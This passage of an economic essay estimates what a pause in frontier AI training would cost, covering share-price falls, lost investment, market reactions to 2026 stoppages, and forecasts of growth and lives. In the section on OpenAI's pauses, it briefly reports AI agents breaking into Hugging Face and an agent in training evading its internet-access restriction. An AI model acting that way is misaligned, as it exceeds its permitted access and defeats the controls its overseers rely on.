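McCluskey assumes that without a pause GDP growth would gradually rise to 30% a year by 2040, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than three years. American growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). McCluskey describes the 30% as closer to what markets would predict in 2028 than to his own estimate, and he thinks growth could well be higher. If investors in 2028 expect much slower growth than this, a pause will cause a smaller fall in share prices.

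The $200 trillion of AI revenue is consistent with that growth rate. If growth rose in a straight line from 3% in 2027 to 30% in 2040, the US economy would grow to about eight times its 2027 size and produce over $250 trillion a year. AI revenue would equal about three-quarters of that, though some of it would come from abroad. Without such fast growth, $200 trillion would be several times the output of the US economy.

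He gets to $200 trillion by assuming that revenue grows as fast as available computing power, at 63% a year at first and slowing to 40%. Each unit of computing power would then earn as much in 2040 as it does today, even after supply had grown several hundredfold. Prices usually fall when supply grows that fast. His starting point may also be too high. He puts AI revenue at $570 billion in 2026, whereas Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK. But the two figures may cover different things. His could be reasonable if it includes chips, since analysts expected Nvidia alone to sell $410 billion of products in its financial year ending in January 2027, according to NDTV.

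The revenue forecast also fits poorly with the share prices in the same model. Suppose AI companies kept a quarter of their $200 trillion revenue as profit, and investors in 2040 paid ten times yearly profit for their shares. The companies would then be worth $500 trillion. Even an investor who demanded a return of 15% a year would pay more than $90 trillion for them in 2028, but McCluskey values all four AI groups at $37 trillion before the pause. Either $37 trillion is too low, and AI shares could fall much further in a pause, or investors expect a far smaller industry than the one forecast.

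The model's figure for "implied AI sector market cap loss", $839.51 trillion, cannot be right. It is nearly 23 times what the AI companies are worth before the pause, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The figure is almost exactly 7.5 times $111.93 trillion, the model's present value of all the AI revenue lost up to 2040. McCluskey's program seems to have multiplied that sum by a ratio of share price to yearly sales. Investors value some companies at 7.5 times one year's sales, but the $111.93 trillion covers thirteen years, so the multiplication counts the same revenue many times over. The losses in the table of sectors add up to $20.02 trillion without this figure, so the mistake may not affect the headline fall, but it gives some reason to distrust how the program handles revenue in the distant future.

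McCluskey's figures are therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting the fall to a tenth of a per cent.

### From share prices to output

At a wealth effect of 3.2 cents per dollar, McCluskey's $20.02 trillion fall in market value would reduce spending by about $640 billion a year. That is 2% of an American economy producing roughly $32 trillion a year. But foreigners own perhaps a fifth of American shares and would mostly cut their spending outside the United States, so the figure falls to about $510 billion. Households also take time to adjust, and in McCluskey's forecast prices partly recover within a year. The $12.69 trillion still missing after a year would reduce spending by about $325 billion, or 1% of output, again excluding foreign owners.

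Cancelled investment needs a separate calculation. If a pause had cancelled all $725 billion of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, and 75% of that money would have gone on imports, American output would have fallen by about $180 billion, or 0.6%. But a pause wouldn't cancel everything, because customers would still need chips and buildings for inference. If half the spending was for training, which is a guess, and 90% of that half disappeared, the $326 billion cut would reduce American output by about $82 billion, or a quarter of one per cent. NDTV reported that the four companies expected to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, so a pause a year later would cost almost two-fifths more.

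These two losses can be added because one is household spending and the other is business spending. The smaller estimates add up to about $410 billion, or 1.3% of output, and the larger ones to about $820 billion, or 2.6%. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2%, a pause could plausibly cause anything from a year of very weak growth to a moderate recession.

Neither estimate includes the drop in spending by workers who lose their jobs, or the possibility that lenders might stop lending. Both also leave out the central bank's response. It could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, and it would have more room to do so than in the 2010s, because ten-year government bonds recently yielded more than 5%.

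### Predictions of a crash without a pause

AI shares could crash even if governments never restricted training, and economists disagree about how much damage that would do. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics expects a fall in AI investment to take only about 0.3 percentage points off American growth. The firm reasons that developers would finish projects already under way, that much of the equipment is imported, and that technology companies have hired few people who could lose their jobs. The estimate is close to the quarter of one per cent above, but it covers only the fall in investment. The firm treats weaker consumer spending after a fall in share prices as a further risk.

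Krugman expects something much worse. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, he wrote in November 2026 that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely cause a recession", probably one worse than the slump after the dot-com boom of the 1990s. He thinks unemployment could stay high for several years even if the recession was short. He also thinks Taiwan and Korea would feel most of the lost investment. That is consistent with his forecast of a recession because he had agreed earlier, in his discussion with Furman and Bernstein, that the wealth effect would be the main channel.

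Furman pointed out that stock-market crashes alone have rarely caused recessions. The recession after the dot-com crash was fairly mild, and Planet Money suggests that this was partly because that boom relied less on debt. Debt is growing quickly in the AI boom. NDTV reported that the four big technology companies, which once paid for their data centres out of profits, increasingly have to borrow or sell shares, and that they have committed almost $2.4 trillion to leases, energy and other obligations. Bernstein is worried about loans that outsiders cannot see and about AI companies financing one another. If he is right, the sums above leave out an important part of the loss.

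Some forecasts for the stock market are as severe as McCluskey's. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in August 2026 that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending doesn't pay off. By November, according to Krugman, hyperscaler shares had dropped 27% from their peak, close to the 34% McCluskey predicts for a pause.

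Investors might have suffered part of the loss even without a pause, which complicates any estimate of what a pause would cost. Capital Economics forecast that AI investment would grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, the year McCluskey's pause begins. A government that stopped training at the height of the boom would probably be blamed for the whole crash. If it acted after a crash, there would be less market value left to lose.

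AI companies go bust when customers won't pay enough for their products, but under a pause customers may want the existing models as much as ever. Capital Economics' mild forecast depends on that demand staying firm. However, a pause would affect every frontier developer at once, whereas in a bust the stronger companies might keep building.

In either case, workers might not get their jobs back. Furman fears that companies would replace people with AI during a recession and not rehire them when it ended. Research described by Planet Money suggests that companies automate more in recessions. A pause on training wouldn't prevent this, since employers could keep using the models they already had.

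### Where the money and workers would go

The stock market can lose $20 trillion in value without anybody putting $20 trillion elsewhere. Whenever one investor sells a share, another has to buy it, and the price falls until somebody is willing to. Some people overlook this when they argue that the market as a whole would lose little because money leaving AI shares would move into other shares. Investors may well come to prefer other companies, however, and the near-complete recovery of non-AI shares in McCluskey's forecast is consistent with that.

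The objection is stronger for workers and materials. When a reader asked whether an AI slowdown would tank the economy, the journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that people often subtract data-centre construction from GDP growth and assume that everything else would stay the same. He thinks the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere.

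There is some evidence that data centres are taking workers and materials from other uses. Rainey reported that housebuilding fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres crowded it out. Businesses in several parts of the country could not find enough construction workers, according to The National Memo, and computer prices, which had been falling for decades, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1%. With fewer data centres to build, electricians could wire houses and borrowers might pay lower interest rates. But an electrician in rural Texas may need to move to find such work, and a housebuilder may hesitate to start just after share prices have crashed. Other industries would eventually use the workers and materials, but not necessarily in the first year.

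Chips could be moved to other work much faster. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that one way to enforce a pause would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference. Customers would then get cheaper and faster answers from existing models, and they still have many uses to discover. Only 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025, according to Rubinton and Patro's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). Semafor's opinion column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, and that this would require more data centres.

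Cheap inference would benefit customers but wouldn't protect chip makers at first. Once the company in the earlier example stopped development, it had two and a half times as much computing power for its customers. Even if their demand grew by 63% a year, they would take nearly two years to use the extra capacity, and until then the company could buy chips only to replace old ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that investors marked down chip makers for a related reason in January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 led them to think that training might need far less spending. So McCluskey's 56% fall for semiconductors could be realistic even if people used AI more than ever.

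The hardwired pause might be easier on chip makers because it would bring them orders for replacement chips. Nautilus reported that Fithian and Holliday argue their plan would not crash the US economy. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, which they wrote with Eichengreen for Mint, argues that countries would keep the economic benefits of inference, but it does not estimate investors' losses. Whether the replacement orders would offset the lost ones depends on the price of the new chips. Nvidia can charge a great deal for a chip because its customers are racing to train better models, which they would no longer be doing under the hardwired pause.

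## Checking the estimate against the stoppages of 2026

We can't test McCluskey's forecast of a 28% fall directly, because nobody has tried an international pause. But 2026 had smaller interruptions. The US government forced a leading model off the market for about 18 days, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress. If investors believed that almost any slowdown would ruin the industry, AI shares should have dropped each time.

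### How to read a market reaction

Suppose a chip maker's shares fall by 3% on the day after an announcement, while the wider market falls by 2%. The announcement accounts for at most the difference of one percentage point. If these shares usually move one and a half times as far as the market, they would probably have fallen by 3% anyway, and the announcement accounts for none of the fall. Economists call this kind of comparison an event study.

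The method works badly for news that affects the whole market. AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that a pause would pull the index down with them, so a comparison with the index would hide part of the loss. Supermarket stocks would be a better comparison. Other news on the same day can also swamp the effect.

An announcement often changes only the probability of a pause. If a pause would cut the S&P 500 by 28%, and news raises its probability from 2% to 7%, the index should fall by about 1.4%. The index often moves that much in a day for other reasons.

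### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and kept its other models on sale. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

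Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that similar orders could do "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but did not say how much it lost in sales in June. Its total revenue gives a rough upper limit on that loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. At that rate, eighteen days of sales across all Anthropic products would be about $2.3 billion. The loss was probably much smaller, since customers could use an older Claude model instead.

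Mowshowitz considered 45% growth in three months slow by Anthropic's standards. Lost sales during the suspension cannot explain the slowdown, because almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter. He blames unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI and Fable 5's rules on customer data. Anthropic keeps that data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admits that the policy has "real costs" with customers. This lasting safety rule may therefore have cost Anthropic more than the 18-day suspension did.

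Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, although Fortune (2026) reported that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Investors in other companies could first react on Monday 15 June. That day the S&P 500 rose by 1.7% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite by 3.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/15/2026* (2026). The main cause was a tentative deal between the United States and Iran to get oil moving again. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip makers, rose by 5.5%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

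Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic. MetaTrader's *Stocks Settle Sharply Higher as US-Iran Peace Deal Spurs Optimism* reported that Amazon gained more than 3% and Alphabet more than 2%. But even a serious loss at Anthropic would barely have affected them. If a $4 trillion company owned a tenth of Anthropic and the order cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the owner would lose about $10 billion, or 0.25% of its own value.

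On the Tuesday, Nvidia fell by 2.4% and Micron by 6.2%, but Trading Economics' *US Stock Market Closes Mixed* (2026) attributes the falls to investors taking profits after the rally. The clearest evidence came a week later, on 22 June, when Fable 5 was still offline. Couto's *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (2026) reports that Micron announced a strategic agreement with Anthropic that day and its shares rose by 6.8%, while the S&P 500 fell by 0.4%. Investors evidently still considered Anthropic a valuable customer.

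### What customers and rivals did

Foreign developers reacted within a day. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Z.ai advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Japan, Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

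Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three releases as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising and perhaps for the dates, but models take time to train, so the developers must have been working on these already. Customers would probably have had them soon anyway.

It is harder to tell whether customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth could have come before June. OpenRouter's users may also not be typical, because large companies often buy directly from a developer. A jump in the weekly figures in mid-June would be much better evidence that the suspension drove customers away.

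One large customer did leave, but over a separate dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that week that the US Department of War had announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The department had already expelled the company in March, after that dispute.

Customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models could use older American ones, though Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The suspension immediately gave foreign rivals a selling point, but any loss of trust would take longer to affect sales, because a company that has built its software around one model needs time to test and install another. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that stricter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere grow faster in the long run, according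 to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*.

### OpenAI's pauses and the September calls

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In July its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI prepares its latest models for release with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On 18 August it announced that it had paused this training for two weeks.

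On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. In response, OpenAI paused training again. It gave no end date and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Of the four events, this came closest to a pause that lasts until developers meet a condition. Outsiders seem to have expected it to be short, though. A month later, Mowshowitz was already waiting for OpenAI's next versions.

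OpenAI did not say how much the pauses cost, and it had no listed shares whose price could fall. It kept selling its existing models. Both pauses began in the third quarter, yet Mowshowitz thought Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI in that quarter, which suggests that few customers left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the pauses.

The calls for a slowdown on 12 September stopped no training. They came on a Saturday, so investors could first respond on Monday 14 September. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), published that day, attributed the past year's rise in share prices, despite war with Iran and expensive energy, mainly to optimism about AI. Investors who agreed had good reason to worry about a slowdown. But Trump had rejected the idea by then, so the odds of a compulsory pause may hardly have changed.

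A voluntary slowdown might even benefit the leading companies. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that it could delay stricter laws, keep smaller competitors from catching up, and give the laboratories time to earn back their spending. Chip makers would get none of these benefits. The same news could therefore raise a laboratory's value and lower a chip maker's, with little effect on the index. For both reasons, the trading on 14 September is a poor measure of what a pause would cost, whichever way prices moved.

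### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in a stock-market listing. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In the same essay, he called for federal legislation on frontier AI.

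The delay applied to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It could extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress in January.

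The shares opened about 7% higher that Monday (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed almost 16% higher. The figures below come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), except those for CoreWeave and the chip index, which come from Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on 30 November |
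|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.86% |
| Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company | +10.14% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power | about +9% |
| Alphabet | +7.35% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | +2.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.45% |
| Nvidia | +1.37% |
| S&P 500 | +0.65% |

Anthropic's shares beat the S&P 500 by 15 percentage points but CoreWeave's by only seven, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Anthropic's shares had also traded for too few days to calculate how much they normally move with the market.

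The shares had started to recover before the announcement. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reported that they had dropped below $83 the week before, as AI shares fell more broadly. They gained 10.98% on the Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), and reached $106.45 on the Monday, up about 29% in two trading days.

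The delay may have made investors trust Anthropic more, but the share price doesn't prove it, because other news could also have moved share prices. Over the weekend, people in the industry had spread rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims overblown, but a rumour of a powerful new ability could lift a developer's shares. It would also fit the jump in the shares of cybersecurity companies, whose customers might buy more protection. Alphabet's shares rose after analysts praised its latest model.

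A six-week delay should have had only a small effect anyway. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late and investors demand a return of 15% a year, the company is worth about 1.6% less. Nobody could detect a drop that small in shares that had just moved by 11% and 16% on consecutive trading days. The same calculation for a two-year delay gives a loss of 24%, before counting any slower growth afterwards.

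Anthropic did not publish what the delay cost. It probably saved little on computing, because it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud services over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, but it could use the idle chips to serve customers. Cloud companies would be paid whether or not Anthropic trained a model, so they had little reason to cancel orders for chips.

These contracts would offer less protection in a long pause. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing brought in another $81 billion. That total is less than half of what it owes under the contracts. If its revenue stopped growing for years, it might be unable to pay, and the cloud companies and their lenders would take part of the loss.

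### How an international pause would differ

The stoppages of 2026 make an international pause look cheaper than it would be. Those with a known length lasted weeks, and investors had good reason to expect all of them to end. Even while announcing the delay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he was promising customers and shareholders a better-protected model somewhat later. An international pause could last for years with no certain end, and McCluskey forecasts that much of the damage would come from slower growth after training resumes.

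Each stoppage also bound only one company. A laboratory that stops alone can lose customers to its competitors, so it may lose more than it would if everyone stopped. Chip makers would lose more if everyone stopped. While Anthropic waited, its rivals could keep buying chips to overtake it, but an international pause would remove all the orders for frontier training at once. The rise in chip shares on 30 November therefore offers little reassurance about how chip makers would fare in such a pause.

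Only Washington issued the Fable 5 order, so customers could turn to models from China or Japan. If those countries also paused, their companies could still offer existing models but could not release better ones to attract customers. American companies would therefore lose less business to foreign rivals under an international agreement than the June events suggest. A pause on training would also disrupt users less, because it would leave existing models available, whereas the June order took away one that people were already using.

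OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, chose when to stop and could choose when to start again. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could easily afford to wait six weeks. A government might order a pause when a company is short of money and has promised its lenders a new model by spring.

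## Estimating the growth and benefits given up

Share prices could recover within a few years of a pause while a larger economic cost was still growing. A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* thought McCluskey risked confusing the stock market with the economy, and that the long-term effect would come mostly through productivity, or output per hour of work.

Many people who would lose from slower growth own no shares. An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to a family living on $3,000 than to one living on $100,000, so if AI-driven growth reaches poor countries, delaying it would hurt their people most. People with fatal illnesses have a different reason to object, because they may die before a cure that comes two years late.

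Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues in the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that AI able to do human work would raise economic growth tenfold or more. AI would then account for nearly all growth, he says, and stopping it would be like stopping technology. He compares a pause today with a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies.

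How well the comparison with electricity works depends on how far AI has come. A pause on frontier training would leave existing models running, so it is more like a rule letting people build as many power stations as they want, but only to an existing design. That rule would have been terrible in 1880, before the first public power stations had opened, but much less harmful by 1930.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

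Economists' and AI researchers' forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

| Forecaster | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT | Productivity 0.71% higher after ten years, or about 0.07% a year |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | About 0.5 percentage points a year |
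| Goldman Sachs, an investment bank | 1.5 percentage points a year |
| Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia | Growth of up to 18% a year in his scenarios |

AI Frontiers puts the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates at 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. When both are expressed per year, the gap is about 250-fold.

A Bank of America calculation shows why some estimates are low. The bank estimates that AI can currently transform about 20% of tasks at work, Fortune (2026) reports. Only 23% of those tasks are worth automating at today's prices, and automating them saves about 27% of the labour cost. Labour is about half of all costs. The bank multiplies these figures to get a maximum productivity gain of 0.66%, though the rounded figures here give 0.62%. Slow adoption would reduce the gain further.

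The same method gives an optimistic forecast with different inputs. If AI could do 80% of tasks, automating 90% of those were cost-effective, and each saved 70% of the labour cost, the gain would be about 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add a little more than two percentage points a year to growth.

Acemoglu expects the share of tasks that AI affects to stay low. He separates easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. Anybody can check a transcript, but it may be unclear for a long time whether a teacher has done well. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what an average person does. He thinks AI will affect at most 5% of output. Korinek treats difficulty as a matter of degree and expects AI to master harder tasks as developers train larger models.

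The OECD and Goldman Sachs agree that AI does useful work but disagree about how quickly organisations will adopt it. A hospital that wants software to read scans, for example, may need to get a regulator's approval, arrange payment from insurers, and settle who is liable if the software misses a tumour. The OECD expects obstacles like these to slow adoption for years. Goldman Sachs expects firms to overcome them, as they did with electricity, because there is money to be made.

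Automating a fixed list of tasks makes an economy richer, but the gain stops once the list is finished. Growth of 18% or 30% that continues for years needs a self-reinforcing process, and research could be one. The number of discoveries now depends on the number of human researchers. If AI could do the research, a company could add researchers as fast as it added chips, and some of their discoveries would be better chips and better AI. Growth might then rise from 2% in the first year to 25% in the tenth, in an example from AI Frontiers. Growth would accelerate this way only if the supply of AI researchers grew faster than new ideas became harder to find.

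The evidence AI Frontiers reviewed in May 2026 favoured sceptics of explosive growth. Patents per researcher had not clearly risen, drug approvals were no faster, and the pay of people whose work AI can do had not converged with that of other workers. But most forecasters of explosive growth had not predicted that it would show up by 2026. The economist Servaas Storm (2026) argues that the gains will be small, fade quickly, and never justify the spending on data centres. If he is right, a pause would sacrifice little growth and spare investors some losses.

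The high forecasts depend on models that nobody has built yet, while much of the gain in the low ones could come from models already on sale. A pause would therefore take away most of the gains Korinek describes, but perhaps only a small part of those Acemoglu expects.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. The table shows its annual output after twenty years, starting from 100, if AI raises growth to 2.5% (the OECD's estimate), 3.5% (Goldman Sachs's) or 18% (the top of Korinek's range). Growth falls back to 2% during a pause and returns to the higher rate as soon as the pause ends.

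| Growth with AI | No pause | Two-year pause | Ten-year pause | Ban for all twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 164 | 162 | 156 | 149 |
| 3.5% | 199 | 193 | 172 | 149 |
| 18% | 2,739 | 2,047 | 638 | 149 |

In the lowest case, a two-year pause leaves people 1% poorer than they would have been, and a ten-year pause 5% poorer. With growth of 18%, the losses are 25% and 77%. These figures are too high if existing models keep adding to growth during the pause.

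The same losses look different when measured as lost time. With annual growth of 18%, a two-year pause would delay reaching any given income by about 21 months, and a ten-year pause by just under nine years. Even after the ten-year pause, people would be more than six times as rich as when it began. A healthy 30-year-old might accept that delay, but an 85-year-old might not live to see any of the gains.

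All this assumes that growth fully recovers after a pause. Suppose AI would have raised growth to 3.5%, but regulators stay cautious after a two-year pause and growth settles at 2.75%. After twenty years, output is 170, or 15% lower than without a pause. That is slightly worse than a ten-year pause followed by a full recovery. McCluskey forecasts such a slowdown after his two-year pause, which is why the pause reduces AI revenue so much in his model.

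A short pause might also become permanent. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy and comfortable enough to prefer waiting, they may postpone the restart each time the date arrives.

Growth could also be faster after training resumes than it was before the pause. If chips and methods improve during the pause, developers could then use several years of improvements at once. This would make up for some of the lost growth, but Bostrom worries that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress.

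### What existing models would still deliver

In September 2026, a forum user tried to define the annual cost of a pause in which developers published the weights of the leading models, Fable and Astra, and trained no successors. Each team could spend perhaps a hundredth of the original training computation every year on adjusting the models. People could still connect them to new tools, run them more efficiently, and build companies around them. The user asked how much this would reduce economic growth, and growth in what AI can do, after one year, five years or longer, but admitted that the question was vague and gave no estimate.

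The writer was right to separate the two kinds of growth, because the economy could keep gaining from AI long after AI stops improving. However, the allowance for adjusting models is generous. A hundredth of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a hundred times the post-training limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. Models would therefore improve less under that agreement than the writer imagined.

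Many firms have barely begun to use the models they could already buy. AI Frontiers cites US Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI. But *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation 20, so firms could plausibly spend a ten-year pause learning to use existing models.

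If existing models gave the economy half of AI's expected boost during a ten-year pause, the loss in the Goldman Sachs case would be 7% instead of 14%. But slow adoption doesn't prove that a pause would do little economic harm. A firm may be waiting because current models make too many mistakes, and might adopt only a better one. For example, an accountant who has to check every figure a model produces saves little time, but could save days with a model reliable enough to trust.

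McCluskey is far more optimistic about existing models. In the discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he claimed that growth would rise "comfortably above 5%/year" even if AI stayed as intelligent as it was in 2027, because people would keep adapting it to uses such as robotics. At 5% a year, output would rise by 63% during a ten-year pause, compared with 22% at the usual 2%.

He believes current AI is already intelligent enough for robots to do a fair amount of manual work, and that the remaining problems are ordinary engineering, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. He expects robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, he adds that a pause would help robot makers because they would no longer compete with frontier training for resources.

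Another participant in the forum discussion doubted that robots would replace 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause. The participant also pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of GPUs. Robot developers need GPUs too, partly to train robots in simulation. A shortage would slow robotics less than it would slow language model development, because robotics depends more on collecting data, but it would still make robots more expensive.

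McCluskey's 10% would also be far too little to produce 5% growth. Suppose manual workers earn a quarter of all wages, and labour is half of all costs, as in Bank of America's calculation. Robots that did a tenth of manual work for free would then save 1.25% of costs over about three years, whereas 5% growth requires three extra percentage points every year. To reach that, robots would have to spread much faster after 2030, or do a lot of work that nobody does now.

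### The argument from lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a two-year delay would result in about 124 million deaths and a ten-year delay in about 620 million. Barnett has written that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. That is more than the total number of deaths in a decade at today's rate, though annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages.

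Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die fairly soon without it. He objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If building it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97.1%.

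That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%. If it added only one year, the highest acceptable risk would be 2.4%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if research makes AI safer over time but people keep dying in the meantime. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when P × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁, where P is the remaining risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%.

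If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk is still 18.6%. Another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and 81.4% of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would cause about as many deaths as it prevented.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
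|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The table gives some support to both sides. A ten-year pause is about right if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 5%, even a one-year delay is too long at every speed of safety progress shown. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, because they have less reason to gamble on living for centuries.

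These waits start when superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, when researchers can study the actual system, and he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before using it widely. Barnett's argument implies, however, that if AI accounts for a growing share of economic growth, each year of a pause will cost more the later the pause begins.

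### Who gains from speed

By Bostrom's rule, old and sick people should accept more risk than the young. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left would have 30 and could accept any risk of death below 67%. A young adult with 60 years left would have 80 and could accept only a risk below 25%.

Bostrom argues that poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. On average, they can expect to die sooner than rich people, even though populations in poor countries are younger. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore want superintelligence sooner.

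His reasoning assumes that the benefits will reach them. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that a few powerful people might control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The model leaves out this possibility, since its only outcomes are immediate death for everyone and a long, healthy life. Another reader replied that most rich people are selfish but not cruel, and would help the poor if doing so cost them almost nothing. If that reply is wrong, faster development could do the most harm to the people who, in the model, have the most to gain from it.

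### How much medicine would lose

AI's medical benefits could be much smaller than in Bostrom's main example. If AI reduced deaths by 10% as soon as it became available, a ten-year delay would mean about 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented, instead of 620 million. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would greatly reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world.

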